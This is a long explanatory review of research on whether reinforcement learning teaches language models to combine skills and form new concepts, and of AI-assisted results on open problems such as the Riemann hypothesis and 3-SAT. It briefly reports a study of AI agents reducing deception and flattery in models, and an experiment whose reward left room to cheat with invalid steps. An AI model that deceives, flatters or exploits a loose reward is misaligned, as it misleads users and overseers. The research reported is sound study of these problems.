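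One compositional problem asks for the greatest common factor of *x*⁵ + *x*³ − *x*² − 1 and *x*⁴ − 3*x*² − 4. The first is (*x*² + 1)(*x*³ − 1) and the second is (*x*² + 1)(*x*² − 4), so the answer is *x*² + 1. Someone who can factorize polynomials and knows what a common factor is can solve it.

The transformative problem requires a change of approach. A student can solve the practice problem by going through the cases one by one, with three c's, then two, then one, but in the test problem the number of cases grows with *n*. It is much easier to count all 3ⁿ words and subtract those that can't be made. These are the three words that repeat a single letter *n* times, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3, or 240 for five-letter words.

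In the main experiments, Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 1,000 problems at a time. Exploratory generalization improved most. On one type of logic puzzle, accuracy started at 30% and rose by 61 percentage points at the difficulty used in training and by 53 points on harder puzzles.

Training raised accuracy on one geometry skill by nearly 70 points, from a starting point of 13%, but accuracy on problems that combined two separately trained skills usually rose by a few points at most. Accuracy on the combined problems about common factors of polynomials did not improve at all.

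Training mostly left accuracy on transformative problems near zero. In one case accuracy rose by 10 points, but only because the practised method still worked on some of the easier problems. In another it fell from 70% to 40%, apparently because training had made the model rely more on the practised method.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports a more encouraging result from a similar experiment in programming. The model Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote simulations of objects in moving boxes. It practised features such as rotation and movement separately, then had to combine them in one program. It almost never succeeded before reinforcement learning, but afterwards its success rate on some new combinations was 60–70%. The paper's explanation is that a programmer can join two pieces of a simulation without a new plan, while OMEGA's problems need one. The success rate on problems that needed a qualitatively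 different solution stayed near zero here too.

### The case that reinforcement learning only sharpens

Whether models can learn to combine skills is part of a larger dispute about reinforcement learning. Some think it gives models new abilities, while others think it only makes them more likely to use abilities that the base model, the version before reinforcement learning, already had.

Researchers usually investigate this by giving both models many attempts at each problem. The measure pass@*k* is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. A problem that it solves only 1% of the time seems beyond the model's ability on a single attempt, but the model has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

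Suppose that training makes a model much better at problem A but stops it from ever solving problem B:

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average for one attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 10% | 10% | Almost certainly both |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | Only A |

The trained model looks more than four times as good on a single attempt, even though it can solve fewer problems.

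Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning solved more mathematics, programming and picture-based problems than their base models on one attempt, but the base models solved more when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts.

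Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's working on the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25. They also measured the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions to two competition problems, and found that it was already likely to write them.

In these experiments, imitating a stronger model added more to what a model could solve than practice did. A small model trained to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts each was given. The training runs were fairly small, though, and Yue and colleagues suggest that longer training or interaction with an environment might give a different result.

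### The case that it can add skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that this kind of test often uses problems the base model can already solve, which leaves it little to learn. They invented a task that no model could have seen, using 25 functions that change a string of letters and have meaningless names such as "func_16". One function might reverse the string, and another might repeat part of it.

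The experiment had two stages:

1. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned what each function did by itself.
2. The researchers hid the definitions and trained the model on problems where it had to apply one function to the result of another, rewarding only correct final answers. They kept some functions out of this stage and used them for the test.

They compared this with two other versions of the second stage. One used reinforcement learning on single functions only. The other used pairs of functions but trained the model to imitate its own correct solutions, a method called rejection fine-tuning.

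| Second stage | Two functions | Three functions | Four functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| Imitating correct solutions for pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% | – |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | About 30% | About 15% |

The model had practised only pairs, but it could sometimes apply three or four functions in a row, including functions that had not appeared in the second stage. The skill also transferred to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, if the model already knew the basic arithmetic moves. Yuan and colleagues think OMEGA found little composition because its training never rewarded the model for combining skills. The row for single functions supports this explanation.

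Other researchers found similar effects. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) report in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* that models trained on Countdown learned to handle more numbers and new arrangements of operations, but remained unreliable when the right-hand side of an expression contained most of the steps. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained four models on pairs of linked mathematical problems and tested them on chains of three. All four were more accurate than with ordinary reinforcement learning. The smallest model's accuracy was 69%, compared with 40% under ordinary reinforcement learning, and the largest model's, with 30 billion weights, was 78%, compared with 58%.

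### Models that keep their own shortcuts

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a small model from scratch on invented rules for replacing letters, which made it possible to check every step the model took. For example, one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", so the model can shorten "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". Pretraining included only single steps like these.

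The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the model to reduce long strings to a target letter. They limited the length of its answers, so ordinary step-by-step solutions to the harder problems would not fit. For those problems, the model needed shortcuts, such as turning "bae" straight into "a". It could also have cheated with an invalid replacement, because the reward depended only on the format and the final letter.

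Even with 1,024 attempts per problem, the base model solved 17.5% of the test problems, and none at the two hardest of the five levels. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. The training first made the ordinary steps more reliable. Valid shortcuts became common later, and by the end most of the shortcuts the model used were ones it had found earlier in training.

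Rejection fine-tuning did worse because it trains the model to imitate everything in a successful attempt, including any invalid steps. Reinforcement learning also uses failed attempts, so it discourages steps that appear more often in them than in successful attempts at the same problem. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better because they chose better among shortcuts rather than trying more of them.

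The main result also held for Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained LLM, on a task of simplifying logical circuits. After training, it found within 16 attempts valid short solutions that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before. It could also apply its shortcuts to new variables and to one problem pattern that its training had never required.

This experiment is the best evidence here that an AI model can do what inventors do in Weitzman's model of economic growth, where each useful combination becomes a part for later ones. A shortcut that makes many later problems easier also works like a new concept on a small scale. But each valid shortcut only combines several known steps into one, and the base model failed largely because of the length limit. The experiment doesn't show that the model could find a solution that the original rules would never reach.

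### Where the experiments agree and clash

Tracking individual problems resolves some of the conflict over reinforcement learning. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that training enabled models to solve some problems that the base model had failed in 256 attempts, but made a larger number unsolvable. In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), a model trained with a standard method lost the ability to solve 6.3% of the problems the base model could solve and gained 5.4%. Yue and colleagues can therefore be right that the total number of solvable problems shrinks, even though models also learn to solve new ones.

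A benchmark can also be too easy to settle the question. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a model with a billion weights through 13 stages of reinforcement learning on grade-school mathematics. Its accuracy on one attempt rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They conclude that the model already had the knowledge and only learned to use it more often. That is probably true of this model, but it could already solve nearly all the problems when given enough attempts, so it had little left to learn from them.

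The other evidence came from simple detectors trained to spot reasoning mistakes from the model's internal activity. The detectors worked about equally well at every stage. This suggests that the model's internal representation of mistakes hardly changed, although an improvement of three percentage points gives little reason to expect a large change.

The order of training also matters. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning only sharpened models that had first imitated correct solutions to the same questions. When the researchers skipped that step and applied reinforcement learning to a partly pretrained model, its one-attempt accuracy and pass@32 both improved. Their explanation is that a model mostly refines the solutions it has already seen, and must find its own if it hasn't seen any.

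Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether a model can learn to combine skills without any examples of combining them. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had seen worked examples of two-part chains of linked arithmetic problems learned to solve chains of three to five parts through reinforcement learning. Models that had learned only the individual parts didn't improve at all, even though the training rewarded them for solving whole chains. Yuan and colleagues' model, however, learned to combine its string functions without having seen any worked examples of doing so.

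Pretraining may explain the difference. Llama's pretraining data probably included plenty of ordinary code in which one function uses another's result, so the model may only have had to apply a familiar pattern to new functions. Abdulsalam and colleagues likewise found that shortcuts emerged only if pretraining had organized the single steps into useful sequences. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues that two base models with similar scores may respond very differently to reinforcement learning, depending on which skills they have and what stops them from combining those skills.

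The experimental results are more consistent about what to train on. In OMEGA and in Yuan and colleagues' work, training models on separate skills did little to help them solve problems that combined those skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports the same result and also finds that training on combined problems improves the separate skills too. The success of *RL Grokking Recipe* in programming is an exception, perhaps because pieces of code are easier to combine.

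Both experiments that looked for qualitatively new approaches found almost none, but they used models with 4 billion and 7 billion weights. Researchers use small models because they need to control the training and can't afford to repeat it on the largest ones. Leading developers train much larger models on many more kinds of problem, so these failures are weak evidence about GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The benefit of practising combinations is more likely to carry over to larger models, since *Composition-RL* found it at every size tested, from 4 billion to 30 billion weights.

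## What AI results on open research problems show

Researchers can control what a small model knows. The largest models have instead been tested on problems nobody had solved. A model can't retrieve a solution that doesn't exist, so solving an open problem takes at least some recombination. The remaining questions are which ideas in the solution were old, which were new, and what people contributed.

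### Erdős's problems

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, wrongly credited GPT-5 with solving ten of the more than a thousand problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The ten were listed as open in a database kept by the mathematician Thomas Bloom, but "open" meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had retrieved published solutions, which was useful, but it hadn't solved the problems itself. Live in the Future (2026) recounts that Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation" and that Weil deleted the post.

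A case from January 2026 is harder to classify. Neel Somani, a software engineer, gave ChatGPT an Erdős problem and had a full solution fifteen minutes later. While working, the model had found a 2013 forum post in which Noam Elkies of Harvard solved a similar problem. Its proof differed from his in important ways and was more complete, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *AI Models Are Starting To Crack High-Level Math Problems*. The model evidently did more than copy, but a reader who saw only the final proof couldn't have told how much it drew on Elkies's solution.

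In May 2026, an OpenAI model settled a much better-known question by disproving Erdős's conjecture that the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart among *n* points on a flat surface grows only slightly faster than *n*. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the tools it used were not new, although nobody seems to have applied them to this problem before. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard thinks people had made little progress partly because they believed the conjecture.

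In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns rules that use polynomials to move every point in space to a new position. It was that if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant has the same non-zero value everywhere, the rule never sends two points to the same place. In the counterexample, the determinant is −2 everywhere, but the rule sends three points to the same place. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard found the result "very exciting", but Fortune (2026) reports that it left mathematicians wanting more. A counterexample can settle a question without providing ideas that help with other problems.

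### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

There are 78,498 prime numbers below a million, and the standard estimate is too high by about 130. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the number one counts up to. Formally, it says that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, explains that no tighter bound on the error is possible.

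On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes running all 175,187 files through Lean's own checker and the relevant parts through a second, independently written checker, neither of which found an error.

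In March, the mathematician Terence Tao had said he thought a proof would require either a new type of mathematics or "a new connection between two previously unconnected areas" (quoted in Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Tao set this standard in advance, which makes the success better evidence. But his second possibility is a kind of recombination, so we can't tell whether Claude formed a new concept without looking at what the proof contains.

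The proof descends from a method that the Soviet mathematician Sergei Stepanov introduced in 1969 for a simpler relative of the problem. The relative concerns equations in finite number systems, and proving it requires a tight limit on how many solutions such an equation can have. Stepanov's method works roughly like this:

1. Build a polynomial that equals zero at every solution of the equation.
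2. A polynomial whose highest power is 300 has at most 300 roots, so the equation has at most 300 solutions.
3. Roots can be repeated. For example, (*x* − 2)³ has the root 2 three times over. If every solution is a triple root, each one uses up three of the 300, so there are at most 100 solutions.
4. The more often each root repeats (its multiplicity), the tighter the limit.

Mathematicians check for repeated roots by differentiating, since a polynomial and its derivative both equal zero at a repeated root. A whole number such as 12 has no derivative, so it was unclear what could replace multiplicity in a problem about ordinary primes.

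The new proof replaces it with a long chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Each link in the chain imitates some multiplicity. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's announcement, in which he singles out Claude's suggestion for the length of the chain. For a sum over the primes up to *X*, Claude proposed about √*X* links, or a thousand links for the primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this line to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

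Theta lifts and Stepanov's method were both well known, but using a thousand theta lifts to do the job of Stepanov's method appears to be new. Alpöge chose the general direction, which was to combine two ideas that had worked together in a simplified setting, and found the corresponding situation in the real problem. Claude then "far outpaced" him in an area of mathematics where he admits he has little expertise. Alpöge's contribution was therefore substantial, but he could not have done the rest himself.

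By the definition used for the surveyor, this is recombination, though of an extraordinary kind. Whether the proof also gave mathematics a new concept depends on what others can do with it, and Williams reports that it is too long and rough for anyone to tell yet. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide, but it still leaves thirteen steps unproved. There is some reason to expect the main ideas to become clearer, because a 76,000-line version, more than 200 times shorter than the original, appeared five days after the announcement, and Rubinstein's checks confirmed it too.

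### Three results in theoretical computer science

Suppose a host has to choose guests subject to conditions such as "Ann comes, or Bob comes, or Carol stays away". Each condition has three parts, and the host wants to meet every condition by satisfying at least one of its parts. Computer scientists call this problem 3-SAT. With 100 possible guests, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, guest lists. Until October 2026, the best method with a proven speed took about 1.307ⁿ steps for *n* guests, which is about 4 × 10¹¹ for 100 guests. Improvements since 2005 had changed 1.307 only in the fourth decimal place or beyond.

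Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, progress of this kind had to stop at some base above 1. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm that, for any fixed number *c* above 1, even 1.001, takes less than *c*ⁿ time on large enough problems. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) reports that the result came with a Lean proof, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) states that an internal Claude model, with no human input, found the core of another refutation on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI released its own.

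On this problem, AI systems found the central idea, and people improved its presentation. The simplifications came quickly, which suggests that the idea could be reached with existing concepts. Computer scientists had built many results on the assumption that no such algorithm existed, so they had little reason to look for one. Wood's explanation for the unit-distance problem may apply here too.

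OpenAI's Fourier transform algorithms also broke a limit that people had stopped questioning. A Fourier transform calculates the strength of each frequency in a series of measurements, such as a sound recording. The direct method takes about *n*² steps for *n* measurements. The fast Fourier transform, which engineers have used since the 1960s, splits the measurements into two halves, transforms each half in the same way, and joins the results. It takes about *n* log *n* steps, where log *n* is the number of times *n* can be halved before reaching 1.

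In October 2026 OpenAI published slightly better AI-generated algorithms for the Fourier transform and for multiplying whole numbers, as Scott Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The mathematician David Harvey noted that most experts had believed *n* log *n* to be the best possible for multiplication. In late November, according to Andreas Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal* (December 2026), OpenAI proved that the smallest possible number of steps for a Fourier transform of *n* measurements, in the standard model of such calculations, is about *n* times the square root of log *n*. For 65,536 measurements, the direct method takes about 4.3 billion steps, the fast Fourier transform about a million, and the new method about 260,000. These figures ignore constant factors, which may well make the new method slower in practice.

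The second result is more impressive in one respect, because blind search can't produce it. A system needs only one good combination of steps to find a faster algorithm, but to prove that no algorithm of that type can be faster, it needs an argument that covers every possible combination.

Who contributed what is clearest for the Aaronson–Ambainis theorem. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis asked whether quantum computers could answer yes-or-no questions about random data while reading exponentially less of it than ordinary computers. In 2009 they reduced this to a question about polynomials. The chance that a quantum computer answers "yes" is a polynomial in the bits of data, and the polynomial is simple if the computer reads few bits. They conjectured that such a simple polynomial can't vary much unless at least one bit has a noticeable influence on it.

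For example, no single bit has much influence on the average of 10,000 random bits, but that average also hardly varies and is nearly always between 49% and 51%. If the conjecture is true, an ordinary computer can read the most influential bit, then the most influential of those left, and so on, until the remaining bits can barely change the answer. On most inputs, it would then never need exponentially more reads than the quantum computer.

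In November 2026, a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence, running a non-public Anthropic model, found a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!*, adds that experts have gone through the proof and understood it. Many excellent mathematicians had failed to prove the conjecture, but people had formed the concept of influence, seen its connection to quantum computing and stated exactly what needed to be proved.

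### The elliptic-curve records

In other cases, AI has mostly applied a human idea faster. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2. One solution is *x* = 3, *y* = 5. The straight line that touches the curve at that point crosses it again at *x* = 1.29, *y* = 0.383, which is another solution in fractions. Repeating steps like this produces every fractional solution. This curve has rank 1 because one starting point is enough. A curve of rank 2 needs two independent starting points, and mathematicians don't know whether the rank has an upper limit.

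Raising the record rank of an elliptic curve from 28 to 29 took 18 years. In September 2026, Alpöge and the cryptographer Ava Howell used Claude to find curves with ranks of at least 30 and 31 within a few days. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that the prompt was fairly simple, although both knew the field well. Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li have since found a curve of rank at least 32, according to *Elliptic curve rank growth in multi-quadratic extensions* (2026).

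Quanta's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026) reports that these AI-assisted searches used a technique Elkies pioneered in 2006. A searcher starts with a family of curves that already share many independent starting points and looks for members with extra ones, rather than testing curves at random. In one such family, nearly every curve has at least 17 independent starting points, and one has at least 28. *An elliptic K3 surface X/Q(t) with Mordell-Weil rank 17, I* (2026) notes that before the summer of 2026, every known curve with a rank above 24 came from families on the same geometric surface.

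Elkies's technique works like a new concept because it shortened every later search. Claude's part was closer to what Klagsbrun offered in 2019, when he persuaded Elkies to resume the search and, according to Quanta Magazine, told him that he had computing power and was "willing to write fast code". Higher records also do little to show whether ranks have a limit. Answering that question may well take an idea that can't come from searching known families.

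### Whether mathematicians use the AI's ideas

Mathematicians disagree about how original these results are, partly because the results differ. In October, OpenAI's AI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that mathematicians had expected such a proof to need new concepts, but the AI found hidden connections between old ones. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof partly relied on, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

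An August result on the same subject got a different reception. Anthropic had asked Claude to try to settle the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it proved something else about the distribution of primes. James Maynard of Oxford told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea, which this new result seems to provide". Maynard hedged with "seems", and an idea can be new and real without being as significant as the concept of a limit. But he is a leading expert on prime numbers, and his remark is hard to reconcile with the claim that LLMs only rearrange what they have read.

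Seeing whether experts use an idea again is a better test than asking for their impressions of it. In early October OpenAI also proved that Landau–Siegel zeros don't exist. These would have been extreme exceptions to a more general version of the Riemann hypothesis, and Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal and others had spent decades trying to rule them out. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how mathematicians immediately began to rework the proof. Ben Green of Oxford produced a version that Tao considers "particularly elegant", but Green got it through conversations with OpenAI's Astra and wrote that "no human originality is claimed". An undergraduate, Kevin Barreto, used AI to cut the argument to three pages. Bryce Kerr, who wrote another version, asks an AI to explain the new ideas and then tries to fill in the details himself.

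These mathematicians are clearly learning from the AI's argument, though mostly to prove the same theorem again. At least one AI idea has also been reused on a different problem. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Alpöge's timeline of the steps towards the Riemann hypothesis begins with a "Stepanov determinant" that OpenAI announced on 6 October. Within six weeks, an idea from one company's AI had become a starting point for a proof by another company's AI. This is how invention works in Weitzman's model. The example is modest because the determinant adapts Stepanov's method and has been public for only two months, whereas mathematicians took much longer to discover everything they could do with limits.

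### Choosing what to work on

People posed all of these problems except the one Claude solved by accident. A researcher also has to decide which questions are worth asking and which approaches look promising, and there is much less evidence that AI can do this well.

According to Anthropic, Claude volunteered in August to write up its unplanned result as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. This showed some judgement, because Claude did more than follow instructions when it identified something of value in a failed attempt. But a single example chosen by the company that made the model is weak evidence of a general ability.

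Two studies from August 2026 tested how well AI can do research on making AI systems behave as intended. In one of them, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery, in small open models. The agents' best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Each behaviour could be measured, so the agents could try a method, see the score and try again. The comparison shows that the agents were good at improving a score, but not whether their methods were new.

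In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton tested models without a score to guide them. They showed models 92 pairs of research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with expert judgements 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Guessing would average 50%, but on 92 pairs it would reach 60% or more about one time in 25. The chance is higher for the best of several models, so it isn't certain that any of them had useful judgement. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored near 50% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Models had become much better at mathematics in the meantime, but apparently no better at judging research proposals.

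The human figure of 77% means that people also often disagree about which proposal is better, and experts' favourites don't always turn out best. A model could in principle have good taste that differs from theirs. To find out, researchers would have to carry out both proposals in many pairs and compare the results, which would be slow and expensive. This also makes it hard to train a model to do better, because reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt.

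Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The mathematical results fit this well. Lean can check whether a proof is correct, so a system can discard millions of bad attempts without good judgement about which to make. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky makes nearly the same distinction. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". This alarms him because he thinks that improving AI is itself testable, so the two sides disagree less about the gap than about how much is testable.

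It's less certain that the gap is growing. The best score on the Remote Labor Index has also risen steeply, so AI is improving at some work that no program can reliably check. Progress in mathematics looks faster, but there is no common scale for comparing a proof with an animated advertisement. Williams suggests that models might solve the hardest mathematical problems while struggling to plan a wedding, which is a reason not to infer general ability from even a famous proof.

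### How each definition treats these results

Under definitions based on breadth, these results improve AI's performance in one area without making it more general. They add nothing to AI's score on the ten-ability test by Hendrycks and colleagues, because GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics. The results count for more with Chen, Belkin and colleagues, who judge AI as people judge each other. Their highest tier of evidence is revolutionary scientific discovery, and the Riemann proof at least comes close to that.

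Researchers who define intelligence by efficient learning can reply that Claude had read most of number theory, and that nobody knows how much of the proof was already in its weights in some form. Mathematics also meets the ARC Prize Foundation's two conditions for automating a field, which are thorough training data and exactly checkable answers. Saying that a system with this record has little intelligence is still a strange use of the word, but a supporter of Chollet's measure can say that Claude has enormous skill and that the proof doesn't show how efficiently it acquired that skill.

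These results matter most for definitions that require new ideas. Abram Demski predicted that a system would draw new conclusions from existing knowledge, and he can cite the quasi-Riemann proof as an example. Zahavy can note that Claude didn't need an Einstein-like jump to new axioms, since the proof uses only Lean's three standard ones. That is true but proves little, because mathematicians can also define limits, and nearly every other concept they have invented, without adding axioms.

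Byrnes doubted that an LLM could build a whole field on a new concept. The series of results from OpenAI's determinant to the Riemann proof is the closest thing yet to a counterexample, but Alpöge chose the direction and combined the ideas. People also published each step, which made it available to the next model. A full counterexample would require AI systems that choose their own questions and build only on their own earlier results.

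## Whether a model trained on human text can form concepts the text lacks

The Riemann proof built on published mathematics, so it can't show what an LLM would do with a subject that its training text never mentions. In March 2026, Steven Byrnes wrote that he expects LLMs to fail at such subjects, because people learn a new subject through changes in their brains over weeks or months, while a finished LLM's weights are fixed.

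### Why imitating a learner may not be learning

Byrnes starts with the deep Q network, a program from 2013 that learned to play Atari games. It has one rule for choosing the next move and another for permanently adjusting its weights afterwards. It plays at random at first and improves with practice, without copying an expert. Byrnes thinks the human brain learns in broadly the same way.

Suppose a developer records a million rounds of this program learning the game Breakout, and trains a transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, to predict its moves. The developer then fixes the transformer's weights and lets it play. Byrnes argues that it wouldn't keep improving as the original program would:

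1. The program improves because practice keeps changing its weights, and later changes build on earlier ones.
2. The transformer's weights no longer change. Only its activations do, which are the temporary numbers it calculates while processing what is in front of it.
3. To keep improving in the same way, it would have to work out in its activations what millions of changes would have done to another network's weights.
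4. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could search through every possible program, find the one that produced the moves, and carry on running it. A real transformer can't do this. Training only finds the version of the transformer that best predicts the recorded moves.
5. The only practical way to find out what millions of steps of learning produce is to run them, and a developer who does that is no longer relying on imitation.

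Byrnes applies the same reasoning to people. An LLM might imitate Joe as he is today, or Joe after a month of studying category theory, but it couldn't imitate the process that changed him, at least not in a way that would generalize to someone who spends years building a field that isn't in the training data. Byrnes accepts that in-context learning can mimic a few steps of weight changes, so future LLMs might match what a group of geniuses could do in a minute, but he doesn't think they could match a century of the group's work.

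One commenter replied that the limit comes from the transformer, not from imitation. A transformer's layers run one after another, so in producing one word it can carry out only about as many successive steps of learning as it has layers. If this is right, reinforcement learning during development doesn't remove the limit, because the finished model still has the same number of layers.

Another commenter cited an experiment in which a network trained on the record of another program's learning seemed to overtake that program. Byrnes answered that the training data probably also included the program's later, better games. Someone who has watched a friend fail nineteen times and then win can also win quickly, but has only learned how to win that game. The commenter conceded that the published graph didn't settle the matter. Byrnes suggested ending the training record while the program is still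 improving, then checking whether the network gets better than any play in that record.

A third commenter reported a very small, related success. A network learned to imitate a method for choosing between options with unknown payouts, using records 50 steps long, and then kept learning up to the hundredth step. But the task was simple, and the network was an older type that rewrites its memory at every step, which an ordinary transformer doesn't do.

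### Linear algebra without the training data

Byrnes also proposes a thought experiment in which a developer removes linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, and everything that builds on it from an LLM's training text. Somebody then puts linear algebra textbooks in the trained model's prompt. Byrnes predicts that the model couldn't answer hard questions that the books leave open, or develop the subject further. He thinks adding Arthur Cayley's notes from inventing the matrix wouldn't help.

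This is difficult because the ideas depend on each other. For example, nobody can understand what an eigenvector is without first understanding how to multiply by a matrix. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns the pair (1, 1) into (3, 3), because 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3 and 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3. The result points in the same direction but is three times as long, so (1, 1) is an eigenvector of the matrix.

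A student who finds a linear algebra textbook baffling on the first day may find it obvious after a few weeks, because the student's brain has changed. An LLM's weights stay the same for every word it produces, so Byrnes says that it looks at the textbook "with fresh eyes" each time. It has one pass through its layers to make sense of matrices, then multiplication, then eigenvectors, and each layer can use only what lower layers have computed. Byrnes thinks there are too few layers to make sense of a whole subject like this in one pass.

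On this view, notes don't solve the problem because they are just another textbook to the model. Byrnes points out that a student who received her own finished notes before the course began would still have to spend weeks learning the subject.

### Three replies to the thought experiment

Byrnes's main critic in the discussion agreed that current LLMs would fail, but thought that later ones might succeed without changing their weights.

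One reply is that written reasoning removes the limit on successive steps. Each word the model writes comes from its top layer and goes back in at the bottom. If a model has 100 layers and writes 1,000 words of reasoning, it can take up to 100,000 steps in a row. But the top layer can pass back only its choice of word. Choosing one word out of 100,000 conveys at most 17 bits of information, far less than the top layer has calculated.

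The critic also argued that stored activations can substitute for updated weights. An LLM keeps some of the numbers it calculated for each earlier word and can use them when processing later ones. If it works out what a matrix is and writes a clear explanation, its early layers may store a rich representation of the idea at the explanation's final full stop. The model can then use that representation when processing every later word.

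Byrnes replied that a good textbook already contains such explanations. If one more paragraph could make eigenvectors clear in a single pass, some possible textbook could too, and he doesn't believe any could. The critic answered that reinforcement learning might select for the missing skill. A model could learn to write explanations that suit its own early layers, try several, and detect when one isn't working. The critic conceded that this might be messy and very inefficient, and that developers might need methods designed for continual learning instead.

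A model's ability to form new concepts depends largely on whether a written explanation saves it from working everything out again. Suppose each concept in a subject rests on three earlier ones, and the subject is ten levels deep. Someone who has to unpack a top-level concept completely must deal with 3¹⁰, or 59,049, basic ideas, while someone who already understands the ninth level needs to think about only three. If stored activations let a model treat a concept such as "eigenvector" as a single idea, it also needs to handle only three. Otherwise, each new level triples the number of basic ideas it must work through.

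Byrnes gives good reasons to expect difficulty, but not to think that success is impossible. He claims that no possible text could be good enough, but nobody has calculated how many layers a model needs to understand a matrix from a good explanation. GPT-6 Astra learned the rules of unfamiliar games with fixed weights, particularly when an adapter preserved its reasoning between moves. That shows some learning from experience, though a short game is far simpler than a new branch of mathematics.

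A commenter worried that the same argument, made ten years ago, would have implied that models couldn't do programming jobs that take a person eight hours, since people learn things during such a job. Byrnes replied that someone who had read two billion lines of code, which would take about a century of reading day and night, could do those jobs without learning anything new. This may be true, but Byrnes could say much the same about almost any success on a subject covered in the training data. The linear algebra experiment is valuable because it rules out that explanation in advance.

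### Writing new material into the weights

If fixed weights are the problem, developers could change them. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Sakana AI that turns a document into a small change to a model's weights, so the model can answer questions about the document without having it in the prompt.

The change is a low-rank adapter, or LoRA. A layer's weights form a matrix *W*, and the adapter replaces it with

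*W*′ = *W* + α*BA*

where *A* and *B* are much smaller matrices and α sets the size of the change. If *W* has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers. With *B* 1,000 by 8 and *A* 8 by 1,000, the adapter needs only 16,000.

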